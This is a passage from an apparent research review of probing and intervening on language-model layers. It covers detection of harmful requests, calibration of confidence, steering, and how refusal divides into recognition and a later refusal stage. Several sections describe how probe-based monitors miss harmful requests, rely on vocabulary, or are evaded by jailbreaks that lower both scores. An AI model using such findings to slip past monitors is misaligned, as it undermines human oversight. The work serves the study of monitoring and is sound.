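| Weckauff and colleagues | Harmful response | Average over the response | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned | AUROC peaks at 50–75% depth |
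| Weckauff and colleagues | Self-described misalignment | Average over the answer | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned | AUROC above 0.9 from 12.5% depth |
| Chen and colleagues | Request and response together | End of the written reasoning | QwQ-32B | Clearer at layer 64 than at layer 32 |

Test prompts can change how probe accuracy varies with depth, even for the same model and probes. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 categories of harm at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were accurate at nearly every layer on held-out data from the same source as the training data. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from a different source, the combined probes did well in the middle layers but missed more requests in the first and last layers.

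The flat curve on familiar data is weak evidence because each probe had only ten harmful and ten safe prompts, so the held-out tenth was about two prompts. Shah and colleagues also read the output of the attention step instead of the full residual stream. In the residual stream, accuracy on HarmBench was low at most layers and peaked somewhat before the middle.

Late peaks may therefore be partly due to testing on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues and the self-harm study both trained and tested on examples from the same dataset. But familiarity doesn't explain every result, because Weckauff and colleagues' probes for harmful behaviour peaked in the middle layers on familiar data. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested mostly on unfamiliar datasets and still found the last third of the layers slightly better than the middle third in two of three models. The exception was Mistral-7B, where the middle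 third was better (84.7 compared with 83.8).

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four models using the same prompts and method. Tsatsos chose the probe's layer eight times for each model, each time leaving out a different group of prompts. The median choice was at 56% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B, 68% and 69% in two other Qwen models, and 85% in Qwen2.5-14B. The choices for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 58% to 96%, even though any two shared six of their seven groups of training prompts. The best layer found with a few hundred prompts may therefore depend as much on which prompts were used as on the model.

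The label matters too, since Weckauff and colleagues found two different profiles in the same models. The effect of token position is harder to isolate, because studies that read different tokens usually differ in other ways too. A probe at the end of a prompt can use only the request, while an average over the response includes what the model wrote. Researchers can also add text for the probe to read. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appends a short reminder to the prompt and reads its last token at about two-thirds of the depth, where the study found malicious and benign prompts easiest to separate linearly. One version of the reminder concerns intent and another of the same length does not, so comparing them can show whether the model computes something extra when the text draws attention to intent.

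### How much of the score comes from vocabulary

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious requests mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on the last layer of several models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases also usually exceeded 95%. On other datasets, the probes missed most harmful requests. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caught only 29% of those in HarmBench.

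To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on the same Llama model still flagged 79% of these harmless prompts from one dataset, but only 4% after they were paraphrased. The probe had apparently learned how dangerous requests tend to be worded.

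This doesn't show that the last layer lacks information about harm. When harmful and ordinary training prompts differ in style, a probe can separate them without using their meaning. Tsatsos avoided much of this problem by training on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen. The best classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.73, while the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93.

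The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Probes trained on XSTest scored 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. Training on matched words therefore reduced the probes' reliance on alarming language but did not remove it.

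These figures come from layers past the middle of the network. Two results from Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that surface cues account for much of the score in early layers. When they replaced the harm directions in Llama with random ones, F1 was still 77.2, about three points below the result from the first 10 layers. When they read the first token of the prompt instead of the last, F1 was 80.6. The vector at the first token cannot depend on anything that follows it, so this score must come from how the prompts begin. Jailbreaks that open with a role-play instruction could provide such a cue.

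A direct test would repeat the XSTest comparison at every layer. A probe on an early layer that mostly encodes vocabulary should score about as well as a text classifier, and scores should rise above that level where the model begins to represent what the words mean together. However, a text classifier trained on 450 prompts is a weak baseline, because it can't relate "murder" to "kill" if only one of them appears in its training data. The model's embeddings already contain such relationships. A probe trained on the average embedding of the prompt's tokens would be a better control, because it would use these relationships but ignore word order and context. Researchers could also shuffle the words of the test prompts. If an early-layer probe's score barely changes, the probe isn't using the sentence's meaning.

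### Severity, topic and ambiguity

Nearly all these probes were trained on yes-or-no labels. A probe that scores every harmful request above every harmless one has an AUROC of 1, whether it gives all the harmful requests the same score or ranks them perfectly by severity. The depth profiles therefore cannot show whether deeper layers compress the differences within a category.

Weckauff and colleagues had graded labels but reduced them to two classes for their probes. Their rubric gives a 3 to a response that normalises a stereotype and a 5 to one that gives guidance for serious violence, but the probes treated both as harmful. Researchers could use the same data to test whether deeper layers sharpen the boundary of the harmful category and compress the differences within it. They could train one set of probes to separate responses scored 2 from those scored 3, and another to separate 3 from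 5. If deeper layers have both effects, the first set should improve with depth relative to the second.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports a probe that classified the severity of harmful chat dialogue into five levels with an accuracy of about 0.915, using the output of an unmodified pretrained text encoder. The full system, which trained the encoder further on several tasks at once, was less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary pretraining already captures the emotional intensity of text, and that further training specialised the encoder for other distinctions. This resembles the loss of detail that the theory of category learning predicts, but the study compared two versions of an encoder, not different depths. Emotional intensity is also an imperfect measure of severity, since a calm request for help with a nerve agent is more dangerous than an angry insult.

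At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for 95% of the squared size of the weights in Shah and colleagues' 55 probes, so the probes for different harms were nearly the same. Their probes for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 even shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". As with the probes for types of deception, this similarity may come from a contrast the probes shared in training, here between harm and ordinary instructions, rather than from strong compression of topic in the model. A classifier trained to choose among the 55 categories at each layer would show whether the topic remains readable.

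Mohammad and Bayazıt's paths differ by topic on average. In Llama, paths for requests involving violence passed the threshold at layer 9.1, while those for social stereotypes passed it at layer 19.4 and rose less consistently. These averages suggest that some information about the type of harm remains, but they don't show how well a monitor could identify the type in a single request.

Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 59% to 81% of toxic prompts. These rates give only a rough indication of how probes treat ambiguous requests, because they don't show how the scores are distributed. Prompts in the second group might mostly get intermediate scores, which would let a monitor send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. They might instead get a mixture of very high and very low scores, in which case the probe would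 rate many harmless requests as clearly harmful. To find out whether a model still represents ambiguity at a given depth, researchers could ask several people to judge each request and train probes to predict the share who consider it harmful.

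## Confidence read from middle and final layers

Confidence is a harder test for deep readings than lying or harmful intent because it is a matter of degree. A lie detector needs only a yes or a no, but a confidence monitor has to distinguish an answer the model barely preferred from one it strongly preferred. The last layer may have to produce the same token in both cases. If its vector made that token stand out equally each time, it would show which token the model chose but not how close the choice was.

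Pretraining discourages overconfidence, because a model that assigns 99% probability to a word that follows only 60% of the time has a higher training loss than one that assigns it 60%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from words to answers, predicting that a pretrained model's answer probabilities will match how often it is right if the model can tell from the question how its answers would be distributed. The prediction does not cover models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of accurate probabilities.

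Even an accurate token probability can differ from the chance that the answer is right. A model that has high confidence that Australia's capital is Canberra might begin its reply with "Canberra", "The" or "It", so each would get only part of the probability. Cacioli used the gap between two candidate answers' scores, which avoids this problem but still measures preference rather than correctness.

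### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated confidence score matches the share of answers that are right. The most common measure of miscalibration in deep learning, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

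ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in bin m that are right, and conf_m is the average confidence of all answers in that bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and researchers read a confidence score for each answer at two layers. The scores from both layers divide the answers into the same two groups.

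| Group | Right answers | Score from layer A | Score from layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 stronger answers | 45 (90%) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 weaker answers | 20 (40%) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Layer A has an ECE of 0, while layer B has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.245. But both have an AUROC of 0.77, because they rank the answers identically. (AUROC here compares right answers with wrong ones, and ties count as half.)

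An operator with labelled examples could correct layer B's scores by mapping 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.40. Isotonic regression, a standard correction, fits a curve that never falls as the original score rises, so it can't reverse the order of two answers. A poor ranking is therefore a more serious problem than a high ECE. Good calibration alone is not enough, since a layer that gave every answer 0.65 would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

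Two limits are useful for checking published ECE figures. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and never larger than the square root of the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

### Calibration in many languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests, MMMLU (exam questions in 15 languages) and Belebele (a reading test in 122 language variants). They applied each model's own output step to the vector at each layer, rather than training probes, and recorded the probability of the answer the model finally gave.

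In English, the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, the best layer was slightly earlier, at layer 24 of 32 or later in Llama and layer 26 of 32 or later in Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. These "intermediate" layers are in the last quarter of the network. Compared with the last layer, ECE at Llama's layer 29 was more than 13 percentage points lower for German and more than 16 points lower for Hindi, but slightly higher for English.

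Zhou and colleagues also used separate validation questions to choose the one layer with the lowest average ECE across languages. The table compares this layer with the last one. "Corrected" values are those after isotonic regression.

| Model and test | Layer | ECE | Corrected ECE | Corrected Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMMLU | Last | 22.4% | 20.2% | 0.226 | 0.641 |
| | Chosen | 14.3% | 13.1% | 0.208 | 0.714 |
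| Aya, MMMLU | Last | 24.4% | 9.2% | 0.220 | 0.683 |
| | Chosen | 17.6% | 10.7% | 0.225 | 0.667 |
| Llama, Belebele | Last | 17.7% | 11.1% | 0.191 | 0.690 |
| | Chosen | 13.7% | 12.4% | 0.174 | 0.713 |
| Aya, Belebele | Last | 15.7% | 8.3% | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| | Chosen | 15.4% | 14.0% | 0.190 | 0.668 |

The chosen layer had a lower ECE in all four comparisons, but after correction the last layer was better in three of them. AUROC and the corrected Brier score were both better at the earlier layer for Llama and at the last layer for Aya.

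Aya's lower ECE may come simply from lower confidence. Its last layer is overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% on MMMLU and an accuracy below 50%. The output step typically gives the final answer little probability in early layers and more in later ones. As average confidence rises to 77%, it must pass the accuracy level, and ECE can fall there even if the layer is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same effect could explain a result on mathematics problems in Bengali, where Llama was right only 18% of the time. With one measure of confidence, its ECE was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23.

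This doesn't explain the result for Llama on MMMLU. In languages other than English, Llama was underconfident on average (34.5% confidence and 41.2% accuracy), and confidence read from the earlier layer also ranked its answers better. The output step evidently extracted useful information from the earlier layer that it did not extract from the last one.

The ECE figures for MMMLU should be read with some caution. For a Mistral model on Bengali questions, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 49.7% and a Brier score of 0.117. A standard ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is about 34% here. Averaging the bins without weighting them by size could produce the higher figure. AUROC and the Brier score are safer guides here because they do not use bins.

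Averaging several layers helped more than choosing one. For each language, Zhou and colleagues averaged the layers that were better calibrated than the last layer. This reduced Llama's ECE on MMMLU to 6.0%, or to 3.1% with a separate isotonic correction for each language. But the last layer received only one correction, shared by all languages. Correcting it separately for each language would show how much of the improvement depends on reading other layers.

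### From an internal signal to a stated number

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

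q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest at p = q, so the model gains most by stating its actual chance of being right.

Accuracy hardly changed with training, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%, while average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40 and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The first ECE figure looks too low, because confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.52 before training and ECE can't be smaller than that difference. If so, calibration improved more than reported.

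To see what training had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues applied the output step to each layer at the token where the model writes the number. Before training, the model ended with most of the probability on high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers moved many wrong answers towards low numbers. Yet training barely changed how the activations at this token were arranged at any layer, with a similarity measure staying close to its maximum of 1. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a signal about its reliability, and that training mainly sharpened the late step that turns this signal into a number.

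*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. The signal appeared first at the line break just after the answer, before the instruction to rate confidence, at about 35–40% of the depth. It then appeared at the token before the stated confidence, at about half the depth. It explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not.

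The evidence that training changed only a late step is weaker. The similarity measure compares the overall arrangement of activations, so a small shift along a direction that matters for confidence could leave the similarity score near 1. Training also changed weights throughout the network. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, 2025) likewise found that calibration develops throughout the network, not only in its final step.

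In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. They then trained probes on activations around the first marker to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The AUROC was 0.614 at layer 0, 0.729 at layer 8, 0.738 at layer 16, 0.692 at layer 24 and 0.737 at the last layer. Only about 150 of the 649 test answers were right, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.02. The middle layer therefore had no measurable advantage over the last when each had its own trained probe.

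### Detecting wrong answers before the model calls them certain

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) used a probe to correct a model's stated confidence as the model produced it. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B answered mathematics problems by filling in a form with their reasoning, their answer and a "yes" or "no" for whether they were confident. Qwen wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

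Li and colleagues trained linear probes at the six fixed tokens between the answer and the "yes" or "no" to distinguish wrong answers marked "yes" from right answers marked "yes". AUROC was near chance in the early layers, rose towards the middle and then levelled off. They chose layer 18 in Qwen and layer 16 in Gemma, both near the middle, because the intervention needed layers after it to act on, so the choice is not evidence that the middle layers were more informative than the last ones.

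The intervention rescales the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, in the next four layers:

z′ = [1 + (g − 1)s] z

Here z is a head's output and g is a scaling factor learned for that head. The probe's score is used as s if it is at least 0.5, and otherwise s is 0, so the head's output does not change when the probe gives no warning. Qwen has 128 of these scaling factors in layers 19–22, and Gemma has 32 in layers 17–20.

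| Model and tokens changed | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers switched to "no" | Right answers switched to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no change | 21.9% | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen, last token before the verdict | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, the five tokens before that | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma, no change | 26.3% | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma, last token before the verdict | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
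| Gemma, the five tokens before that | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The two percentages on the right cover only answers that the model originally marked "yes". Because correct answers are more common than wrong ones, even a modest error rate among them matters. If three-quarters of Qwen's "yes" answers were correct, about 28% of the answers switched to "no" at the last token would be correct.

The rise in Qwen's AUROC from 0.665 to 0.903 shows that its activations contained far more usable information about its mistakes than its stated confidence did. The last layer may still have contained this information too. The probe and the scaling factors were both trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and the intervention used the results of that training to change the "yes" or "no". All the problems came from one mathematics dataset, so the probe may not work as well on other subjects.

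### Estimates that lie along a curve

All these probes score activations along a straight direction. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show what such a direction can miss. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers therefore knew what the model was estimating and the spread of its predictions.

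As the mean μ varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation σ fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. They traced another when σ varied and μ stayed at 500. At each layer, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to choose among nine values of μ, with a separate direction for each value. Accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values, because the direction that separates neighbouring values changes along the curve.

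Suppose, for example, that the estimates from 300 to 700 are evenly spaced around a half circle, and a probe measures position along the straight line between its two ends, from 0 to 1. The estimate 300 scores 0 and 350 scores 0.04, while 450 scores 0.31 and 500 scores 0.50. A change of 50 in the estimate therefore moves the score about five times as far near the middle as near the end. A monitor using this probe would have trouble telling apart nearby estimates at either end of the range, even though their activations are as far apart as those in the middle. If the curve bent further than a half circle, two different estimates could get the same score.

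Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700. The model's estimate shifted towards 500, but the spread of its predictions became much too wide. The average activations for different estimates lie along a curve, and the midpoint of the straight line is far from it, so it matches none of the estimates. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. Moving along a straight direction meant to represent the estimate had therefore changed the model's uncertainty as well.

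The probe directions spanned more dimensions in deeper layers, until the last layer, where they spanned fewer. The probe still identified the nine means almost perfectly at the last layer, so the estimate was not lost. The last layer is likely to keep the estimate in this task because the next token depends directly on both μ and σ. It might not preserve the model's estimate of its chance of being right as well if the model never has to state it.

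### Explanations for a middle-layer advantage

If the last layers compress activations towards the output token, a trained probe should do worse there than in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that their probes did about as well in late layers, which is evidence against a large effect. However, Guo and colleagues probed tokens around a marker in the model's reasoning, and Li and colleagues probed tokens after the answer. Compression might be stronger at the token where the model chooses its answer, which is where Zhou and colleagues took their readings.

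Instruction tuning could instead distort the output probabilities of a model that was well calibrated after pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that reinforcement learning can do this. *DiCal* (2026) traces overconfidence in such models to both a shift in the final output and changes in the layers before it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that tuning mainly on English makes the last layer less reliable in other languages. Their evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from comparing the same model before and after tuning.

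The answer format could also contribute to the earlier layer's advantage. Llama's average confidence on Chinese questions was 23%, but if the probabilities of the four answer letters added up to 100%, the largest would be at least 25%. So some of the probability probably went to other tokens. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 100% would show whether this explains any of the advantage.

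A probe may also do better because it learns from labels. It can use thousands of activations and many examples marked right or wrong, while the output probability is a single number not fitted to those examples. This could account for much of the gain that Li and colleagues report. It does not explain Llama's better ranking at an earlier layer, because Zhou and colleagues used the same output step throughout and trained nothing. *LayerLens* also found a small advantage from earlier layers. A score based on how a token's rank changes across layers had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. But *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* found that the final token's probability follows largely the same path across layers whether or not the model is certain, so such paths may not reliably indicate confidence.

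Researchers could separate these explanations by training identical probes at a middle layer and the last layer of a model, before and after instruction tuning, using the same token and the same labelled answers. They would also use those answers to fit a correction to the output probability, separately for each language, and compare all the scores by AUROC on new questions. Compression would make the last-layer probe worse than the middle-layer probe both before and after tuning. If tuning is responsible, the last layer's disadvantage should appear or grow only after tuning, either in the probe or in the output probability alone. If the labels are responsible, the two probes should perform about equally well and both should beat the corrected output probability, before and after tuning.

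## Interventions: does the most readable layer drive behaviour?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones at layer 14 shows that the activations there differ, but not that later layers use the difference. To test that, researchers change those activations, let the rest of the network run and see whether the output changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that people use the word "represents" for both kinds of evidence, although the second is much stronger.

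The layer where a property is most readable can differ from the layer where it drives behaviour, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote and a property can stay readable after the model has finished using it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore studies the layer where the probe's average score rises most steeply, among those close to peak accuracy, rather than simply the most accurate layer. The model seems to be forming the concept where the score rises most steeply.

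### Activation patching and the random-direction control

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt and replaces the vector at a chosen layer and token with the vector from another prompt. A more selective version keeps the original vector h and adds a push along one direction:

h′ = h + c·v

Here v is a direction of length 1, usually taken from a probe, and c is the length of the push. If later layers don't use this direction, the output should hardly change.

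A large enough push in any direction can disturb a network, so researchers repeat the test with random directions and the same c. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. A random push therefore disturbs the vector by the same amount but barely moves it along v. This control rules out general disruption as the explanation, but v could still carry some other property that the model uses.

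### Pushing along the digit-count boundary

Cacioli used this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to test whether the stretched boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers affects how the model compares numbers. At each of five layers, Cacioli took the direction from a probe that separated numbers below 10 from the rest. Cacioli then pushed along that direction while the model judged which of two numbers was larger, and measured how much its confidence (again the score gap between the two answers) changed.

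| Layer (of 32) | Change from category push | Change from random pushes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 43.6 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 10.8 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34.3 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12.1 |

The effect at layer 5 is about 35 times as large as at layer 16 and about 60 times as large as at layer 27. (Cacioli's text gives the factor of 60 for layer 16, which does not match the table.) The layer 5 effect is also about as large as the natural difference in confidence between pairs that cross the boundary and pairs that do not. Yet the category structure is clearest in the middle and later layers, peaking near layer 23, so Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most readable geometry is not the one that drives behaviour.

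The size of the push may explain part of this decline. At each layer, Cacioli made the push as long as the probe's weight vector. If the two categories lie a distance d apart and the probe's output has to change by 1 between them, that vector needs a length of roughly 1/d. If d is four times as large at a later layer, the push is a quarter as long and the gap is four times as wide, so the push is 16 times smaller relative to the gap. Distances between activations tend to grow with depth, as Nikolaou and colleagues found in a similar Llama model.

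The effect of random pushes of the same length also shrank with depth, so the ratio in the last column is a fairer comparison between layers. At layers 16 and 27 the ratio is about a sixth of its value at layer 5, but at layer 23 it is still half. Pushes at early layers still have more effect by this measure, but pushes at the layer with the clearest structure also change behaviour.

It is also unclear what the push changed. The probe was trained on the numbers 4 to 20, where the two-digit numbers are also the larger ones, so the push may have altered the apparent size of the numbers instead of their category. The push also raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8, which Cacioli takes to mean that the direction plays different roles at different depths.

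### The parallel result for number magnitude

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a similar test with a direction for the size of a number. Models first compared numerals, which they did almost perfectly, so a push along the direction had little room to change their answers. Cacioli then used comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", which Llama got right 79% of the time.

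Pushing along the size direction at layer 5 shifted the probability of Llama's answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times the effect of random pushes. At layer 23, where numbers are most clearly ordered by size, the ratio was only 1.2. The ratio fell much less in Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 2.9 at layer 13 to 2.3 at layer 22. The digit-count experiment covered only Llama, so the evidence for a steep decline comes from a single model.

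Both experiments also tested only one direction per layer. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the data perfectly, and the model may use one that the probe did not find. A late layer could also use number size nonlinearly or spread it over several directions, and pushing along one direction would miss this.

Two other studies show how easily a push can give a misleading null result. In an experiment on syntax, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found that pushing along a probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour at any strength, but replacing the whole vector at certain layers did. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that a push took effect at the target layer but faded within a few layers. Pushing at a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

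### Where pushes work for other behaviours

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, avoided the problem of unequal pushes by making each push 12% as long as the activation vector it changed. They pushed three models that process text, sound and images along directions for emotions such as joy, then used a separate classifier to judge the emotion in the text each model wrote.

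| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (100% depth) | 20 (74%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |

In Qwen, a push towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random push. The increase was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.55 with a push at four layers together. The effect at layer 18 was therefore about seven times that at layer 27. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues emphasise compares four layers with one. Layer 27 is also the last layer (counting from 0), so no later layer could act on the push.

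These results support the claim that the best layer for reading need not be the best for intervening. Readability may still be a useful guide to where to intervene, because the two curves were moderately correlated in all three models (0.36 to 0.55). The MiniCPM result is weaker than the others, since even pushing at four layers had almost no effect on joy in that model.

For some behaviours, interventions work best in the late layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts whose next token is a fact, such as "Paris is the capital of". Billa applied the model's output step at each layer and checked whether the correct word ranked first. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the correct word never ranked first in the first 16 layers, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering towards a chosen answer worked best in the layers where this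 reading was most accurate, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across five kinds of task. Both measures rise with depth, but the correlation was still about 0.5 after Billa controlled for depth.

A small neural network could find the answer in much earlier layers. For sequences such as the days of the week, it was right 91% of the time at layer 5. So whether the most readable layer drives behaviour depends partly on the method used to read it, and also on the behaviour. Interventions worked in early layers for comparing numbers, around the middle or somewhat later for emotional tone, and in late layers for naming the next word.

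### A truth probe and the features behind it

A single layer can also hold signals that a probe can read but the model mostly doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using prompts that, as in the Tokyo example, tell a model to judge statements incorrectly. They took a truth probe near the middle of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of 16,384.

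One ranking ordered the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and another by how strongly a small change in each feature moved the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

Removing 16 to 54 of the shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Some of this difference comes from the selection, since features counted as shared only if the answer was sensitive to them. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%.

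The probe's score showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 24% when the probe-only features were removed but by just 5% when the shared ones were. A monitor's score can therefore change a lot while the model's behaviour changes little. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, since nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct.

### Recognising harm and refusing

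A probe can detect from a model's activations that a request is harmful even when the model complies with it. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. A probe on the last token of the prompt detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, or 50% depth. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts got a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had classed them as harmful.

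Li and Harris then changed whether the model executed a single later layer while it processed the prompt. This switched the outcome between refusal and compliance in only seven combinations of prompt and layer. In another 170, the model refused either way. Layers after 16 cannot alter the prompt's vectors at layer 16, so in the seven reversals a probe there gives exactly the same score to the run that ends in refusal and the run that ends in compliance.

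The gap is probably wider in layer-skipping models than in ordinary ones. On one set of jailbreaks, a layer-skipping version of Llama gave harmful responses to 42% of prompts, compared with 8% for the original model.

The signal at layer 16 did have some effect, however. In one example, Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its last vector at layer 16 with the one from a matching harmful request. The model began with a sentence that resembled a refusal, then discussed repairs. A random vector of the same length did not produce that sentence. The middle layer seems to influence the decision to refuse without fully determining it.

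Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the parts of the network that perform each step. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair being a base model and its instruction-tuned version. To measure recognition, they trained probes on what each attention step and each MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer) adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they applied the output step to the running total h and calculated

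RES(h) = log Σ_{r∈R} exp(z_r) − log Σ_{c∈C} exp(z_c)

where z is a token's raw score, R is a set of tokens typical of refusals and C is a set typical of compliance. The change in RES when a component adds its output is the amount of refusal it "writes". A component that raises RES by 3 multiplies the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token by e³, or about 20.

Harm was easier to read from attention than from MLPs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 tuned models, however, MLPs contributed more than attention to refusals specific to harmful prompts. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the base models, close to an even share, and 64% in the tuned models. Tuning increased this contribution in every pair of base and tuned models but did not systematically make harm easier to read.

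It is less certain that refusal writing happens in late layers than that it grows with tuning. The 18 comparisons used different prompt formats for base and tuned models. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs identical text, writing still grew in all six, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. RES may also favour late layers because it relies on the output step, which Billa's results show can miss information in earlier layers that another reader finds. A refusal could therefore be determined in earlier layers than RES indicates.

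Weng and colleagues linked the two stages by taking the outputs of selected attention steps from a harmful prompt and inserting them into the run for a matching harmless one. In Gemma4-12B, this raised refusals of harmless prompts from 14 to 58 out of 100. Also resetting selected later MLP outputs to their original values brought refusals back down to 16. In a separate test on three models, resetting MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the shift in refusal scores, while resetting attention at the same layers removed at most 19%.

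The strength of the link varies between models. Resetting MLPs removed less than a fifth of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B, and in Gemma4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs worked nearly as well as resetting the selected ones. Many late MLPs seem to contribute to the effect. The attention layers in the intervention also came after the earliest ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they lay between about 30% and 55% of the depth.

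### What each depth can tell a monitor

A reading from an early or middle layer can therefore show what the model has recognised in a request, while a reading from a late layer is closer to what it is about to do. If a prompt scores high for recognised harm but low for refusal, the model may be about to comply with a request it has recognised as harmful. Some jailbreaks that Weng and colleagues tested produced this mismatch. Others lowered both scores, so a monitor that looked only for the mismatch would miss them.

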